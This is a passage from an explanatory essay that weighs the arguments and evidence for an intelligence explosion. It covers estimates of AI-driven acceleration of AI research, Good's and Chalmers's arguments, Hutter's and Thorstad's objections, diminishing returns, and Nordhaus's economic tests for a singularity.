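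The threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a figure from a 2024 study of one stage of training. A 2026 estimate for all stages is tenfold. Changing that number alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold since companies began to run coding agents on a large scale, which would raise the threshold. The value of each point is probably rising as well, because a model that can finish a research task is worth far more than one that can almost finish it. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

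An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training has two steps that cost the same, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that step to nothing, the total cost falls only by half, and the other step then limits further progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's research agents to robots that pick the apples within reach. The agents may make the easy improvements very quickly and leave the harder ones to people. AI might also get much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as speeding up code, without getting better at most other work.

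Rapid progress alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the strength of the loop as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed faster progress. Progress could also be fast with the number below 1 if something else caused it, such as higher spending on chips.

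Forecasters think a strong feedback loop is unlikely in the near future. In a 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that if AI did take over AI research, there would be about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress happening in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress.

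### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good's argument did not depend on these figures. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument in 2010. He reasoned that people will create human-level AI, probably by a method they can extend, such as training, and so will soon create AI that exceeds them. This AI will be better than people at extending the method, and its successors will be better still, until AI is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Chalmers added that some obstacle might prevent any of this.

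Machines could keep improving forever without producing an intelligence explosion. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5% and so on, every machine improves on its designer, but the total gain is only about 21%. Chalmers responds with a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, in which case the gains don't shrink.

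*Why AI may not foom*, a forum post, writes Chalmers's thesis as a differential equation and gets exponential growth, the case in which a equals 1. The post's second model has two quantities, the AI's ability and its knowledge of how to improve itself, and each grows in proportion to the product of the two. If they start equal, each follows dx/dt = x², and the growth is hyperbolic. The thesis, which nobody has tested by measurement, is therefore compatible with either outcome, depending on how many quantities improve together.

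Hutter, a computer scientist, agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis, including his view that the most likely obstacle is disinclination, meaning that people or machines choose not to go ahead. This obstacle looks more plausible now than it did in 2012. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for companies in several countries to slow down or pause together, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

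AI researchers are split on Good's idea. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could speed up more than tenfold within five years. The median answer was a 41 to 60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, the same as in surveys going back to 2016.

### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

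Klien and Kurzweil can document only that computers are getting faster, so it matters whether speed amounts to intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that it doesn't, because a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among his objections to the singularity.

Hutter imagines minds that live inside a computer. If someone speeds up the minds and their virtual world equally, the minds notice only that events outside seem to slow down. If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation, and their decisions improve. But they receive less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that anyone can do only so much with limited information. An AI that designs chips, for example, would have to wait for the factory to send back results.

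He also asks whether intelligence has a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't improve by thinking faster. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no computer can work it out in full. Hutter helped develop a formal measure that scores an agent between 0 and 1 by how well it achieves goals across all possible environments, so the score can't rise without limit. But whether intelligence appears to explode depends on the scale. If a chess program's score I rises steadily to 1, its score on the scale 1/(1 − I) rises to infinity.

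None of this rules out machines far beyond human ability. The dog in Walsh's example cannot play chess at all, whereas the argument starts from an AI that can already do what a human researcher does. If that AI ran 100 times as fast, it could do a century's thinking in a year, and with enough chips there could be thousands of copies. Hutter sees no good reason to think humans are near the top of the scale, but he found an explosion implausible without growing computing power, even with better algorithms. Those who worry most about the software loop disagree, and the question remains open because algorithms and computing have so far always improved together.

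### Diminishing returns

Even a much more intelligent designer may find each improvement harder than the last. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, illustrates this with computer chess. For more than 30 years, hardware and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like chess, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional only to its logarithm, and after time T it would be about T × log T. For T = 1,000 this is about 6,900, and for T = 1,000,000 it is about 13.8 million. Intelligence would be only about two thousand times greater after a thousand times as long, so Good was wrong to write "unquestionably".

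That conclusion is right, but the chess data don't show that the returns are poor, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. As with Hutter's two scales, the same record looks modest or explosive depending on the unit. For machine design, the relevant measure is how long the next improvement takes.

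In a paper hosted by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that reinvesting intelligence yields good returns. Brains grew from roughly the size of a chimpanzee's to about three or four times that, with no sign that each gain required exponentially more natural selection, and the resulting species could build computers. The comparison is suggestive, but the obstacles to evolution differed from those in engineering.

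The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at an extraordinary rate for a long time, and that its defenders haven't given enough evidence for such growth. His reasons for doubt include the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits. He is right that the burden of proof is on the defenders, because Chalmers's thesis and Moravec's equations both assume the growth they are supposed to explain.

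But the growing difficulty of finding ideas wouldn't be enough to prevent a runaway. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of transistor counts took about 14% more researchers than the one before. Suppose that AI did all the research, and that the amount of research doubled whenever transistor counts did. Each doubling would need 14% more research than the last but would have twice as much available, so it would take 1.14/2, or 57%, as long. If the first took two years, all the rest would follow within another three. This calculation leaves out the experiments, machines and factories that chip research needs in addition to thinking, so Thorstad's bottlenecks are a better objection than his point about ideas.

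A physical limit is weaker support for him. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes a writer who says that a computer able to design faster computers would never lead to infinitely fast ones. That is true, but conventional chips could still become roughly 200 times as efficient as an H100, and a gain of that size within a few years would be a very large change even if progress then stopped.

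### Would the economy show it coming?

Economists have looked for signs of an approaching singularity in the whole economy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, treats it as a point after which computing causes economic growth to accelerate sharply. Whether this can happen depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, especially labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 12.5% more capital relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, computers take over a growing share of the economy as they get cheaper, but if it is below 1, the tasks computers can't do limit growth in everything else.

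*Failed Singularity Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a simulation in which Nordhaus kept the workforce constant, set the elasticity at 1.25 and let technology make capital 10% more productive each year. Economic growth accelerated even though the pace of innovation never changed. But capital's share of income can rise very slowly. With that elasticity, if capital and labour start with equal shares, the effective amount of capital has to grow about 59,000-fold before capital's share reaches 90%.

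Nordhaus derived six tests from his model and found that the data contradicted four. For instance, productivity growth should have been speeding up, but it was slowing down. Capital's share of income should also head towards 100% as a singularity approaches. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the study, he concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

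The tests are good evidence against the idea that decades of cheaper computing were already carrying the economy towards a singularity. They are weaker evidence about the future, because they predate the AI boom and because hyperbolic growth is hard to tell from exponential growth early on. In the earlier example, the exponential curve had reached 1.6 and the hyperbolic curve 2 halfway to the singularity. Economic data would also lag behind developments in AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Those executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

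Robin Hanson instead sees economic history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. As Hutter summarises him, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. If machines with superhuman intelligence brought a similar jump, the economy might double every month or even every week. An economist who applied tests like Nordhaus's to the farming era would have found little sign of the coming industrial era. Two jumps are too few to show that a third is due, but they are a reason not to treat past growth rates as a limit on future ones.
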